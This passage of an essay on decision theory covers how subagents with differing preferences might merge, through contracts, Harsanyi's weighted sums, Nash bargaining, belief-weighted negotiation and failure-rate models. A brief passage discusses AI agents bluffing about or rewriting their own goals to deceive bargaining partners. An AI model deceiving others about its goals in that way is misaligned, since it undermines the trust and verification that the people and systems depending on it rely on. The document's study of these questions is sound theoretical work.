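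If the workshops make tables and chairs, there are no bets and the observer wins nothing. With tables and mattresses, she wins 1 from the second workshop. With beds and chairs, she wins 2 from the first. With beds and mattresses, she wins 2 from the first and loses 1 to the second, for a net gain of 1. She can't lose, and she profits from every combination except tables and chairs. Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if no set of such bets gives the observer a profit on that outcome without risking a loss on another.

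Their main theorem is that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own action. No player expects to gain by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights work roughly like this. The workshops don't need an actual mediator, since the theorem requires only that their behavior could have come from one.

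Players can gain by correlating their choices. In another of Nau and McCardle's games, the only equilibrium in which the players choose independently gives each of them 7. A mediator who picks among six other outcomes with equal probability raises each player's average to 7.5, without either having to adopt the other's goals.

The theorem therefore describes groups that nobody can pump for money although their members want different things. It assumes that the payoffs are known and that the players value money in proportion to its amount. It also doesn't show that such a group does well. Suppose two workshops earn 3 each if both keep their prices high and 1 each if both cut them, while a lone price-cutter earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Cutting always pays one more, so both workshops cutting is the only jointly coherent outcome, and each earns 1 when it could have earned 3. By this standard,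 keeping prices high is the mistake, because the observer could win 1 from each workshop that did so. To collect the extra profit, the workshops need an agreement that binds them. (Outside a thought experiment, they might also need a lawyer.)

### A contract between two pizza eaters

Four years after *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth decided that committees with vetoes also leave gains uncollected. Nate Soares had persuaded him that the members would sign contracts with one another until the committee became a single utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument with their own tastes in pizza:

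| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David share one pizza and get a few random offers to exchange it for another. Either can veto an exchange. John vetoes mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both would like to make the two exchanges together.

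In the contract, John gives up his veto over the first exchange and David gives up his over the second. Suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 20%. David's expected utility would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0, and John's would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. If the contract moves 0.1 of the probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 0.1 from anchovy to pepperoni, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which raises David's expected utility to 2.1 and John's to 1.9.

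This works because the two amounts are equal. If offers of pepperoni are more common, David's promise might move 0.3 while John's still moves 0.1. The frequencies would then be 0.3 mushroom, 0.2 anchovy and 0.5 pepperoni. That gives John 2.3 but David only 1.9, so David would refuse to sign.

The solution is to randomize. When they sign, they roll a die, and David's promise takes effect only on a 1 or a 2. On average it moves a third of 0.3, or 0.1, so David again expects 2.1 and John 1.9. This treats the two flows as independent, though in reality extra anchovy would mean more chances to exchange it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities always exist. Making John's promise more likely to take effect gradually increases the amount of anchovy, and making David's more likely gradually reduces it, so some combination leaves it unchanged.

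### How contracts add up to one ranking

The same method works whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. Each contract shifts probability from an option everyone likes less to one everyone likes more, so the members have a reason to keep signing until the committee's preferences are no longer strongly incomplete.

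After the die roll, the pizza eaters' preferences are no longer strongly incomplete. If both promises bind, their ranking from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If only John's binds, they still can't rank pepperoni against anchovy, but they place both below sausage and above mushroom, so the two can have the same utility. In general, once strong incompleteness is gone, options that the committee can't rank against each other fall into groups, and the committee ranks the groups. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

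This ranks outcomes but not gambles, so showing that the result is a full expected utility maximizer would need a further argument. The members also have to agree on one of many possible contracts, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining could break down. If bargaining succeeds, John and David get more of what they want by giving up vetoes, and therefore some autonomy.

### What could stop the merger

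John and David consider the whole evening when they sign the contract but only the next trade when they decide whether to veto it, which Wentworth and Lorell admit is an odd combination. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a far-sighted pair would accept a mushroom pizza they didn't like to trade it for sausage. One defense is that a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution, may have selected a short-sighted system's preferences in advance. Another option is to make the subagents far-sighted throughout. The value of a mushroom pizza would then fall as the evening ran out, so the contract would need a policy for changing circumstances rather than a fixed ranking.

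Different beliefs can block a contract. John's promise moves 0.1 from mushroom to anchovy, which costs him 0.1 and gains David 0.2. Suppose David thinks his own promise would move 0.3 to pepperoni, at a cost to him of 0.3. He will sign only if his promise is at most two-thirds as likely to bind as John's. But if John thinks David's promise would move just 0.05, which is worth only 0.1 to him, he will sign only if David's promise is at least as likely to bind as his own, so no die suits them both. John and David might be able to bet on how many pepperoni offers will arrive, or insure each other. Wentworth and Lorell hope that such deals could rescue the argument, but they don't show that the deals would.

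Both John and David gain on average from the contract, but it is hard to enforce because one of them always wants to cancel once they have rolled the die. If both promises bind, David expects 1.9, down from 2.0 without a contract. If only John's binds, the frequencies are 0.3 mushroom, 0.5 anchovy and 0.2 pepperoni, and John expects 1.7, down from 1.8. Both were right to sign, but a contract that either could leave after the roll would be worthless. The gain of 0.1 each also has to outweigh the effort of writing the contract. Five toppings make ten pairs to consider, and a hundred options make 4,950.

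Real markets are the obvious test of the claim that traders gain by completing their joint preferences, because most economists still say that markets have no representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell argue that either markets do have one, or somebody could get rich by arranging the missing contracts and keeping a share of the gains. They expect most of the work to be in marketing and in designing contracts whose benefits ordinary people can see.

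Markets seem more likely to remain unmerged because the contracts are hard to make than because everyone has overlooked a fortune. Ann and Bob would have to insure each other against changes in their wealth before they knew who would come out ahead, and the winner would later have to pay. Real traders join the market at different times, hide what they want, and disagree about the future. These obstacles seem to often outweigh the gains from merging, though subagents that could easily make binding promises would face fewer of them.

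### What counts as dominated

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley agreed that the veto rule can lead to dominated strategies but denied that incomplete preferences require it. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know they can trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep the mushroom pizza, although both would rather have pepperoni. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences could follow Thornley's rule, which only forbids choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It could take the anchovy and then either keep it or trade it for pepperoni, and neither is worse than mushroom.

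This answer works better for one agent than for two. Once John has allowed the anchovy, David would like to keep it. John foresees this, so he vetoes the first exchange unless David has made a promise he can't take back. So a committee may still need a contract in cases where a single agent needs only a sensible rule.

Suppose the single agent would choose between anchovy and pepperoni by flipping a coin. One commenter on Thornley's essay about coherence theorems thought that taking the flip would then dominate keeping the mushroom pizza, since the flip might turn out better by the agent's preferences and can't turn out worse. Thornley replied that a strategy is dominated only if the agent prefers the gamble that another strategy leads to, and an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no preference between the flip and the mushroom pizza.

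He defended this with a choice of careers. Someone scores careers for love and for money but is unsure whether to give love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, or the reverse. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher under both weightings. Accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, a better-paid accountancy job 0 and 11, and music 10 and 0. A gamble with a 90% chance of music and a 10% chance of the better-paid job has average scores of 9 and 1.1. If love gets the larger weight, the gamble scores 5.84 and ordinary accountancy 4. If money does, the gamble scores 4.26 and accountancy 6. She therefore has no preference between the gamble and accountancy, even though she doesn't prefer accountancy to either of the gamble's possible outcomes and prefers the better-paid job to it.

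The commenter's standard also leads to a cycle. Take the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, which the agent can't rank even if someone adds or removes a dollar, and use one coin throughout:

1. The album beats a gamble that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails.
2. That gamble beats the egg.
3. The egg beats a gamble that gives the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails.
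4. That gamble beats the album.

In each comparison, one result of the coin flip gives the agent an improvement and the other gives it something it can't rank. The commenter suspected that Thornley had matched the coin's results differently at different steps, but the cycle works with a single flip. Thornley has the stronger argument, because a standard that forces cyclic preferences can't be a good test of whether an agent is wasting anything.

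### Gaps that survive

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proved a theorem about a rule like Thornley's. He was interested in the rule because Thornley had proposed using preference gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His agent looks ahead at the plans still open to it and discards those that are worse than another. It then picks any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than some alternative at an earlier stage. The theorem shows that an agent that reasons backward with this rule is invulnerable, even when chance affects the results. Its preferences can have gaps and needn't be fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

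Petersen argues that such an agent doesn't gradually fill in its gaps as it makes more choices if it knows which choices may come, because its plan already takes them into account. For unexpected choices, his formal results show that the agent's choices remain as open as before if no new options appear. If new options do appear, the rule can force some choices, just as Thornley's rule stops an agent that gave up the egg from taking the egg minus a dollar.

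Petersen proves a limit to this effect. If the options fall into separate classes, and the agent can rank everything within a class but nothing across classes, its choice always stays open among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if eggs are in one class and albums in another, the best egg and the best album never become ranked against each other. The proof assumes transitive preferences and leaves out chance events, and the claim about foreseen choices rests on a conceptual argument.

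Wentworth replied that Petersen's agent fills in all the gaps in its preferences at the start. It picks one of many plans and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it likes hay better, because it might head for the water if it faced the same choice tomorrow.

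Wentworth cares about what an agent does, such as whether it will ever pay to switch from one outcome to another, while Petersen cares about which options the agent was willing to choose beforehand. Wentworth's point is strong for a single plan that covers an agent's whole future, because an observer would never see the mule's second choice. Across many separate choices, an observer may see the gaps. An agent with gaps can refuse to pay even a cent to exchange the egg for the album, or the album for the egg. It can also refuse to pay a cent to exchange the egg for the album plus a dollar, even though it prefers that to the album alone. No utility function allows all three refusals if the extra dollar is worth more than a few cents to the agent.

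Petersen's theorem undermines the claim that an agent must become a utility maximizer to avoid waste, but it doesn't show that a committee will stay unmerged. Petersen distinguishes a group of subagents from a single agent with gaps in its preferences, and calls collusion between subagents the main initial hurdle to building such an agent out of them. His mule can choose between hay and water on a whim. If the mule were a committee of a hungry subagent and a thirsty one, both would care strongly about the choice, and they would have to settle how much weight to give each one's wishes.

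## Merging subagents by adding up their utilities

A hungry subagent and a thirsty one could multiply their utilities by agreed weights, add the results, and take the option with the higher total. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must do this if it maximizes expected utility and never overrides a unanimous preference among its members.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem assumes that each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's own preferences do too. It also assumes that the group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some members prefer the first and none prefers the second, the group prefers the first. The group's utility for any lottery p is then

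U(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where U₁(p) is the first member's expected utility, a₁ is the first member's weight, and b is a constant that affects no choice. Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey’s Aggregation Theorem*, gives a version like this one, in which every weight is positive. Harsanyi's original condition was weaker, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes, and covered only unanimous indifference. That is enough to get a weighted sum, but it allows a weight of zero, or even a negative weight for a member whose gains the group counts as losses.

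The theorem holds because the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, which happens when each member's expected utility is the same in both. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of its members' expected utilities. Suppose one lottery is worth 4 to the first member and 0 to the second, and another is worth 0 to the first and 2 to the second. A fair coin flip between them is worth 2 to the first member and 1 to the second. Because the group maximizes expected utility, its value for the flip must be exactly halfway between its values for the two lotteries. If the coin is biased, the group's value is instead the average weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, meets this condition for every pair of lotteries and every bias.

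The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the group's choices unchanged. Harsanyi saw the result as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare. Amartya Sen later criticized the result as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). One worry is that numbers describing someone's choices between gambles may not measure how well her life goes. Subagents that only need a rule for joint decisions can ignore this worry, but they still have to agree on the weights.

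*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to groups and members who leave some options unranked. Such a group's preferences correspond to a set of aggregation rules, each utilitarian in a generalized sense.

### Alice, Bob and the cakes

Ngo argues that weighted sums give a group too few options. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the number of cakes they get, and they want to merge into one expected utility maximizer. The merged agent gives every cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cakes, so it divides them arbitrarily. Alice and Bob might want it to care about fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent that preference.

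The subagents could toss a coin to decide whose utility function the merged agent will have. But an expected utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, because it values the toss at the average of the two. Ngo adds that the loser will have a strong reason to break the agreement.

One commenter thought Ngo had not really entered the mindset of someone with linear utility. If Alice's utility is proportional to her cakes, she is happy to get nothing half the time in return for slightly more than twice as many cakes the other half. The commenter proposed a merged agent that gives all the ingredients to whoever's cakes need fewer of them. Suppose there are ten units of ingredients, and an even chance that Alice's cakes will take one unit each and Bob's two, or the reverse. If they split the ingredients evenly, each expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 cakes. If all the ingredients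 go to the person whose cakes need fewer, each expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. Maximizing an equally weighted sum of their utilities leads to this second allocation, and both should agree to it before they know whose cakes will need fewer ingredients.

Another commenter made a more general argument. Two agents that merge should want to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither can gain without the other losing. Every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. We can see why if we plot each possible agreement on a graph, with Alice's expected utility along one axis and Bob's along the other. Alice and Bob can choose between any two agreements by tossing a coin with any bias, so they can also reach every point on the line between them. The region of available points therefore has no dents, and at any point on its outer edge we can draw a straight line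 that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this for plans that unfold over many steps.

If the frontier is curved, the ruler touches it at one point, and an agent with those weights chooses that point. If part of the frontier is flat, the ruler can touch that whole part, where every point has the same weighted sum. Alice and Bob must then toss a coin before building the agent to decide which end it will aim for. The commenter expected realistic agents to have curved frontiers, because few of them care about one thing in strict proportion to its amount. The frontier in Ngo's cake example is completely flat, so it is an unusually hard case for weighted sums.

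### Lies, broken promises and bribes

Ngo accepted the first commenter's points but replied that the approach fails if the bargaining is even slightly less idealized. One problem is that agents usually have to ask each other what they want, and they can lie. If Bob claims that a cake is worth 1.01 to him and the merged agent believes him, he gets every cake. Alice then has a reason to claim 1.02. In Ngo's terms, the weighted sum is not incentive-compatible, meaning that members can do better by being dishonest.

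Subagents may also be unable to trust each other to keep the promises a merger depends on. Ngo compares a merger to a marriage, where spouses who each make some of the decisions may make inconsistent ones. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving proper weight to the other's wishes. But a spouse with that much power has little incentive to keep considering the other's wishes, and the other can foresee this. So each keeps some power and accepts some inefficiency.

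Outsiders can also easily manipulate the merged agent when it is indifferent about who gets the cakes. If a stranger offers one extra crumb on condition that Bob gets everything, the agent accepts because the total rises by a crumb, and Alice loses all her cakes.

A commenter suggested that agents could establish trust through Tim Freeman's idea of "secure joint construction". Alice and Bob would both watch the construction of a new agent to replace Alice, so Bob would know what code it runs. Alice would then hand it her resources and shut down. Ngo answered that this helps only if the code contains an explicit utility function, and an AI may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. Even a readable utility function might have started as a bluff. For example, Alice could say that she gets very angry without cake, then rebuild herself so that she really does.

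The other side replied that the agents could agree to use each other's original goals, which they might work out from records of how each AI was trained. Ngo doubted that this would be reliable between equally intelligent agents, because the intelligence used for deception grows along with the intelligence used to detect it. Another reply was that AIs might develop verifiable ways to reveal their internals and use them whenever the other AI does the same.

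So the objection is strong for agents that can't check each other's goals, which is closer to Alice and Bob's situation. It is weak for agents that can, and two programs written by the same company might be closer to that.

### A couple that values fairness

Scott Garrabrant thinks that a rational group may care about fairness between its members, even if this means violating the independence axiom. That axiom says that if you prefer one option to another, mixing the same chance of a third option into both never reverses your preference. *On The Independence Axiom* says that much of the theorem's power comes from independence and calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial, though Thornley would presumably disagree about completeness.

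In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would like best of all. These utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the couple ranks plans by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. Without California, they choose Boston, which scores 3 × 6 = 18, over Atlanta, which scores 6 × 2 = 12. Now suppose there is an 80% chance of the California job offer, which they would accept, and they have to decide in advance where to go if it doesn't come. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 3 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, for a product of 27.6. With Atlanta, Alice expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 =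 8.4, for a product of 30.24, so they choose Atlanta. Bob is already likely to get what he wants, and it seems fair for Alice to have her way if he doesn't.

If the offer never comes, someone could try to exploit the couple by charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant says they would refuse. They chose Atlanta as part of a plan that gave Bob a good chance of California, and they stick to the plan after learning the outcome. As with Thornley's rule for agents with preferential gaps, this defense works only if rational choice may depend on the past. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the independence axiom by considering sequences of choices like this one.

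A commenter objected that both spouses would do better with insurance, making Boston the fallback and having Bob promise Alice more than enough to compensate her for it. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should maximize a sum if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he had deliberately picked a decision so large that compensation might be impossible. Another commenter restored independence by treating Atlanta with a job offer and Atlanta without one as different outcomes. This works, but by Shah's argument the same move would make any behavior count as coherent.

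Garrabrant's method of multiplying utilities is closely related to the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Among all the agreements available, it selects the one that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities under the agreement, and d_A and d_B are what they would get without one. The product is zero if either of them gains nothing, so the solution leaves nobody out when both can gain. It also doesn't depend on units. If Bob doubles all his reported utilities, every product doubles and the same agreement wins, so claiming that each cake is worth 1.01 gets him nowhere.

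### Choosing a leader at random

Cole Wyeth worried that a coalition of this kind would be unstable, because its subagents might pick one of themselves at random to be in charge, which would make the coalition an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. Whether he is right depends on the subagents' utility functions.

Suppose Alice and Bob have ten units of a resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. Alice can make two cakes from each unit, and Bob can make one. If utility is linear in cakes, maximizing an equally weighted sum of their utilities gives every unit to Alice, because she makes twice as many cakes from each one. She gets 20 cakes and Bob gets none. The Nash product is 2x × (10 − x), where x is the number of units Alice gets. It is highest at x = 5, so maximizing it gives Alice 10 cakes and Bob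 5.

If Alice and Bob toss a coin for sole control, she has a half chance of 20 cakes and he has a half chance of 10. They expect 10 and 5 cakes, the same as in the Nash solution. Ngo's cake example assumes linear utility, so they lose nothing by tossing the coin, and his claim is false in this case.

Now suppose that each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes, so each extra cake adds less than the one before. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.24 to Alice and 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58 to Bob. An even split of the resource, which is still the Nash solution, is worth √10 ≈ 3.16 to Alice and √5 ≈ 2.24 to Bob. The split therefore gives each of them about 41% more utility than a random leader would.

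Returns on resources can also increase. Wei Dai described an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, each of which gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants and 0 otherwise. An even split would give both AIs 0.

| Utility | Even split (first, second) | Coin toss for control (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to cakes | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |
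| Square root of cakes | 3.16, 2.24 | 2.24, 1.58 |
| All or nothing (paperclips, staples) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

So Ngo's claim holds when returns diminish, which seems to be the more common case, since people usually value a tenth cake less than a first. This doesn't mean the subagents need to stay separate, because a merged agent with well-chosen weights avoids the waste that a random leader may cause. With square-root utility the frontier is curved, so a weighted sum with weights of about 0.41 for Alice and 0.59 for Bob leads directly to the even split.

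A problem arises if Alice gets a better oven and can suddenly make eight cakes per unit. The Nash solution is still five units each, but with the old weights, the merged agent gives eight units to Alice and two to Bob. If they had known in advance that one person's output would quadruple, with equal chances for each, both would have preferred fixed weights to a new Nash split each time, because Alice's average utility would be 5.0 instead of 4.7 and Bob's 3.5 instead of 3.4. But if nobody foresaw the oven, Bob loses more than half his share because of an event he never bargained over. Fixed weights are efficient for the possibilities Alice and Bob considered when they set them, but dividing resources afresh each time protects Bob better against the ones they missed. This is why Ngo thinks merging into a weighted sum is risky when the members can't consider every possibility in advance.

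Nash's solution can also reward lying. Bob can't gain by exaggerating all his utilities equally, but he can gain by understating how quickly his returns diminish. If he claims that his utility is proportional to the number of cakes he gets, while Alice honestly reports a square root, the product of their reported utilities is highest when he gets 6.7 of the ten units.

### Members who disagree about the future

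All of this assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. In *Why Not Subagents?*, different beliefs were an obstacle to signing contracts, but they can also create gains, because people who disagree can bet. Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a single cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

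Cutting the cake in half gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can give both of them 27. If Alice's weight is more than two-thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its color. If her weight is less than one-third, Bob gets the whole cake, and anywhere in between, the robot cuts it in half. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between two of these options, but neither choice, nor any mix of the two, gives both of them 27.

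*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives a general rule for a machine that serves two people with different beliefs. To stay on the Pareto frontier, the machine must use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. It must also change the weight it gives each person's utility over time, multiplying it by the probability that person assigned to what the machine has observed.

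Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she gives rain a probability of 0.8 while he gives it 0.4. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 2/3 and 1/3. If it stays dry, the products are 0.1 and 0.3, so Alice's weight falls to 1/4 and Bob's rises to 3/4. Before they know the weather, Alice expects her weight to average 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4 ≈ 0.58. Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects his weight to average about 0.58. Both accept the deal because each expects to end up with more than the 0.5 they started with.

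The rule uses the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, in which a hypothesis gains probability when it predicts events well. Here, whichever of Alice and Bob predicts better gains influence over what the machine pursues. Critch also interprets the machine as acting as if it were unsure whether the world works as Alice believes and her wishes ought to count, or the world works as Bob believes and his wishes ought to count. He suggests that to a person whose mind worked this way, the shift in influence might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

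If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula applies. If their beliefs differ, no fixed weighting of their two utility functions works. The merged agent still has a single utility function if we let outcomes include what it has observed. In the cake example, this function puts a high value on red cake for Alice and green cake for Bob, although neither of them cares about color. Their disagreement changes the merged agent's utility function but doesn't make the agent less centralized, because neither person can veto its decisions or a change in the weights.

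That last feature makes the deal hard to keep. Critch and Russell note that the contract works only if both sides are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. They also assume that each side knows what the other believes and has chosen not to change its mind. If Bob has seen a forecast that Alice hasn't, she should want to buy the information from him before she bets against it. Critch lists other gaps, including the incentive to misreport beliefs. He also notes that his rule allows one side a starting weight of zero, although no one who could do better alone would sign such a deal.

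Shifting weights also affect how much influence a dissenter keeps. Suppose the furniture firm gives equal weights to its headquarters, which thinks the glue has a 0.1% chance of failing each winter, and to a foreman who thinks the chance is 5%. After twenty winters without a failure, the foreman's weight has fallen to about 27%. If the glue fails the next winter, his weight jumps to about 95%, but by then the firm has already used the glue in its chairs.

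## When subagent autonomy is worth its cost

If the foreman can refuse the glue outright, he can protect his own workshop's chairs however little influence he has over the firm's decisions. In each of the twenty good winters, his refusal costs the firm only the bulk discount on one workshop's glue. In the twenty-first, it saves a tenth of the chairs. Whether letting him refuse is worthwhile depends on the size of the discount and on how likely headquarters was to catch the problem without him.

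### What separate decisions cost

Workshops that decide separately duplicate work, as when two of them pay designers for nearly the same chair. They can also get in each other's way, for example if one advertises the shared brand as cheap and another as luxury. Each also has only part of the information, so a workshop whose orders fall can't tell from its own books whether people dislike its tables or have stopped buying furniture. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, mention a model by Patrick Bolton and Joseph Farrell in which firms decide independently whether to enter a market. Leaving the decision to the firms helps select a low-cost entrant but causes delay and duplicate entry.

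A common measure of such losses is the price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou set out in *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009). An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. For gains, the price of anarchy is the best total a group could achieve divided by the total at its worst equilibrium. For costs, we invert the fraction, so a higher price always means a bigger loss. The two price-cutting workshops could have earned 3 each, but their only equilibrium earns them 1 each, so their price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3.

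Agents that decide separately can lose out even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose two workshops each have a load of timber to dry and can use either of two identical kilns. A load takes one day alone, but if both loads go into the same kiln, both take two days. If the workshops choose without talking, it is an equilibrium for each to toss a coin, because when one chooses at random, the other has no reason to prefer either kiln. Half the time they pick the same kiln, so the last load is dry after 1.5 days on average instead of 1, and the price of anarchy is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that the ratio for two identical kilns is never higher than this, however many loads there are. With three loads and three kilns, the average is already 1.89 days, and the ratio keeps growing slowly as more loads and kilns are added.

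The price of anarchy measures what a group loses but not how hard the loss is to fix. A phone call would solve the kiln problem, because once the workshops agree to use different kilns, neither wants to switch, but the price-cutters would need a binding agreement.

A center with free and perfect communication can never do worse than separate deciders, because it can learn everything they know, work out what each would have done, and order exactly that. It can also choose plans they would never have reached separately. This assumes that the center wants the best total outcome, has time to do the calculations, gets honest reports and keeps working.

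Economists can drop the honesty assumption in some cases. Under the Revelation Principle, a center that can commit in advance to how it will use people's answers can match the outcome of any other procedure by asking everyone for their information. Alonso and colleagues note that where the principle holds, centralized organizations are at least as good as the alternatives. Anyone arguing for autonomy therefore has to identify which of these assumptions fails.

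### What autonomy protects

The easiest assumption to doubt is that the center keeps working. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) compares two ways of controlling a swarm of drones. If one drone leads, an enemy can break up the swarm by destroying the leader, but if each drone negotiates with its neighbors, there is no leader to destroy. Ngo similarly argues that an attacker who impersonates or corrupts a leader gains control of everything the leader commands. Bennett claims that the leaderless swarm can stay coherent however many drones the enemy disables. That seems too optimistic, because the survivors may be too far apart to communicate, and a flaw in their shared software could disable them all.

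Autonomy also lets the parts use what they know without explaining it to anyone. A foreman may know that a glue smells wrong without being able to say why in a report. If the workshops judge suppliers separately, they can catch each other's mistakes. When circumstances change, a workshop that can act alone doesn't have to wait for orders. Bennett gives the example of "mission command", in which officers near the fighting may depart from detailed orders if doing so serves the commander's aim.

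### A simple model of failure

Suppose a job is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A center fails with probability 0.1 and takes everything with it, so the job is worth 0.9 on average. Now replace the center with three subagents who decide by majority, each failing independently with probability 0.1. The group fails only if at least two of them do, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

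The job is then worth 0.972 before accounting for coordination. If coordination uses up a fraction c of that value, the group does better when 0.972 × (1 − c) > 0.9, that is, when c is below 7.4%.

The benefit depends heavily on the subagents failing independently. Suppose that on half of all jobs the three subagents share a dependency, such as one glue supplier, and so fail together or not at all. The group's failure probability is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064, and the highest coordination overhead worth accepting falls to 3.8%.

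| Failure rate of the center and of each subagent | Jobs with shared failures | Group's failure rate | Highest affordable coordination cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| 10% | Half | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| 1% | None | 0.03% | About 1% |
| 1% | Half | 0.5% | About 0.5% |

The last column can never exceed the center's failure rate, because even a perfect group only recovers what the center would have lost. If the center fails 1% of the time but each subagent fails 10% of the time, the center does better even if coordination has no overhead. Majority voting also raises the failure rate when each voter is usually wrong. Three subagents that each fail 60% of the time fail as a group 65% of the time.

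Adding more subagents has limited value. A group of five with independent failures would fail 0.9% of the time, which raises the largest efficiency loss worth accepting from 7.4% to 9.2%. If failures are shared on half of all jobs, no number of subagents can bring the group's failure rate below 5%. The Moore–Shannon theorem shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts, but Sah (1991) points out that this requires an infinite number of parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

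So far, the model justifies redundancy more than autonomy. The firm could run three copies of its planning office and let them vote, without giving the workshops any independence. But three copies with the same training and spreadsheet will make many of the same mistakes. Failures are less likely to coincide when subagents have separate beliefs, suppliers and methods, and subagents need some autonomy to keep these separate. How often failures coincide in practice has to be measured, including in teams of AI agents.

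The model's biggest omission is unforeseen situations, because nobody has a probability to enter for them. The estimate of how many failures the subagents share also leaves out unforeseen failures, and one of these may be the failure they all have in common.

We can at least compare the losses from guessing the failure rate wrong. Suppose coordination reduces value by 3% and failures are independent. If headquarters and the workshops each fail 1% of the time, switching from headquarters to the group of workshops lowers the average value from 0.990 to 0.970. If they each fail 10% of the time, switching raises it from 0.900 to 0.943. A firm that thinks the two rates equally likely should therefore switch, because it would lose about 2 points if the lower rate turned out to be right, but about 4 if it kept headquarters and the higher rate was right. It should keep headquarters only if it is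 more than about two-thirds sure of the lower rate.

### How far one error spreads

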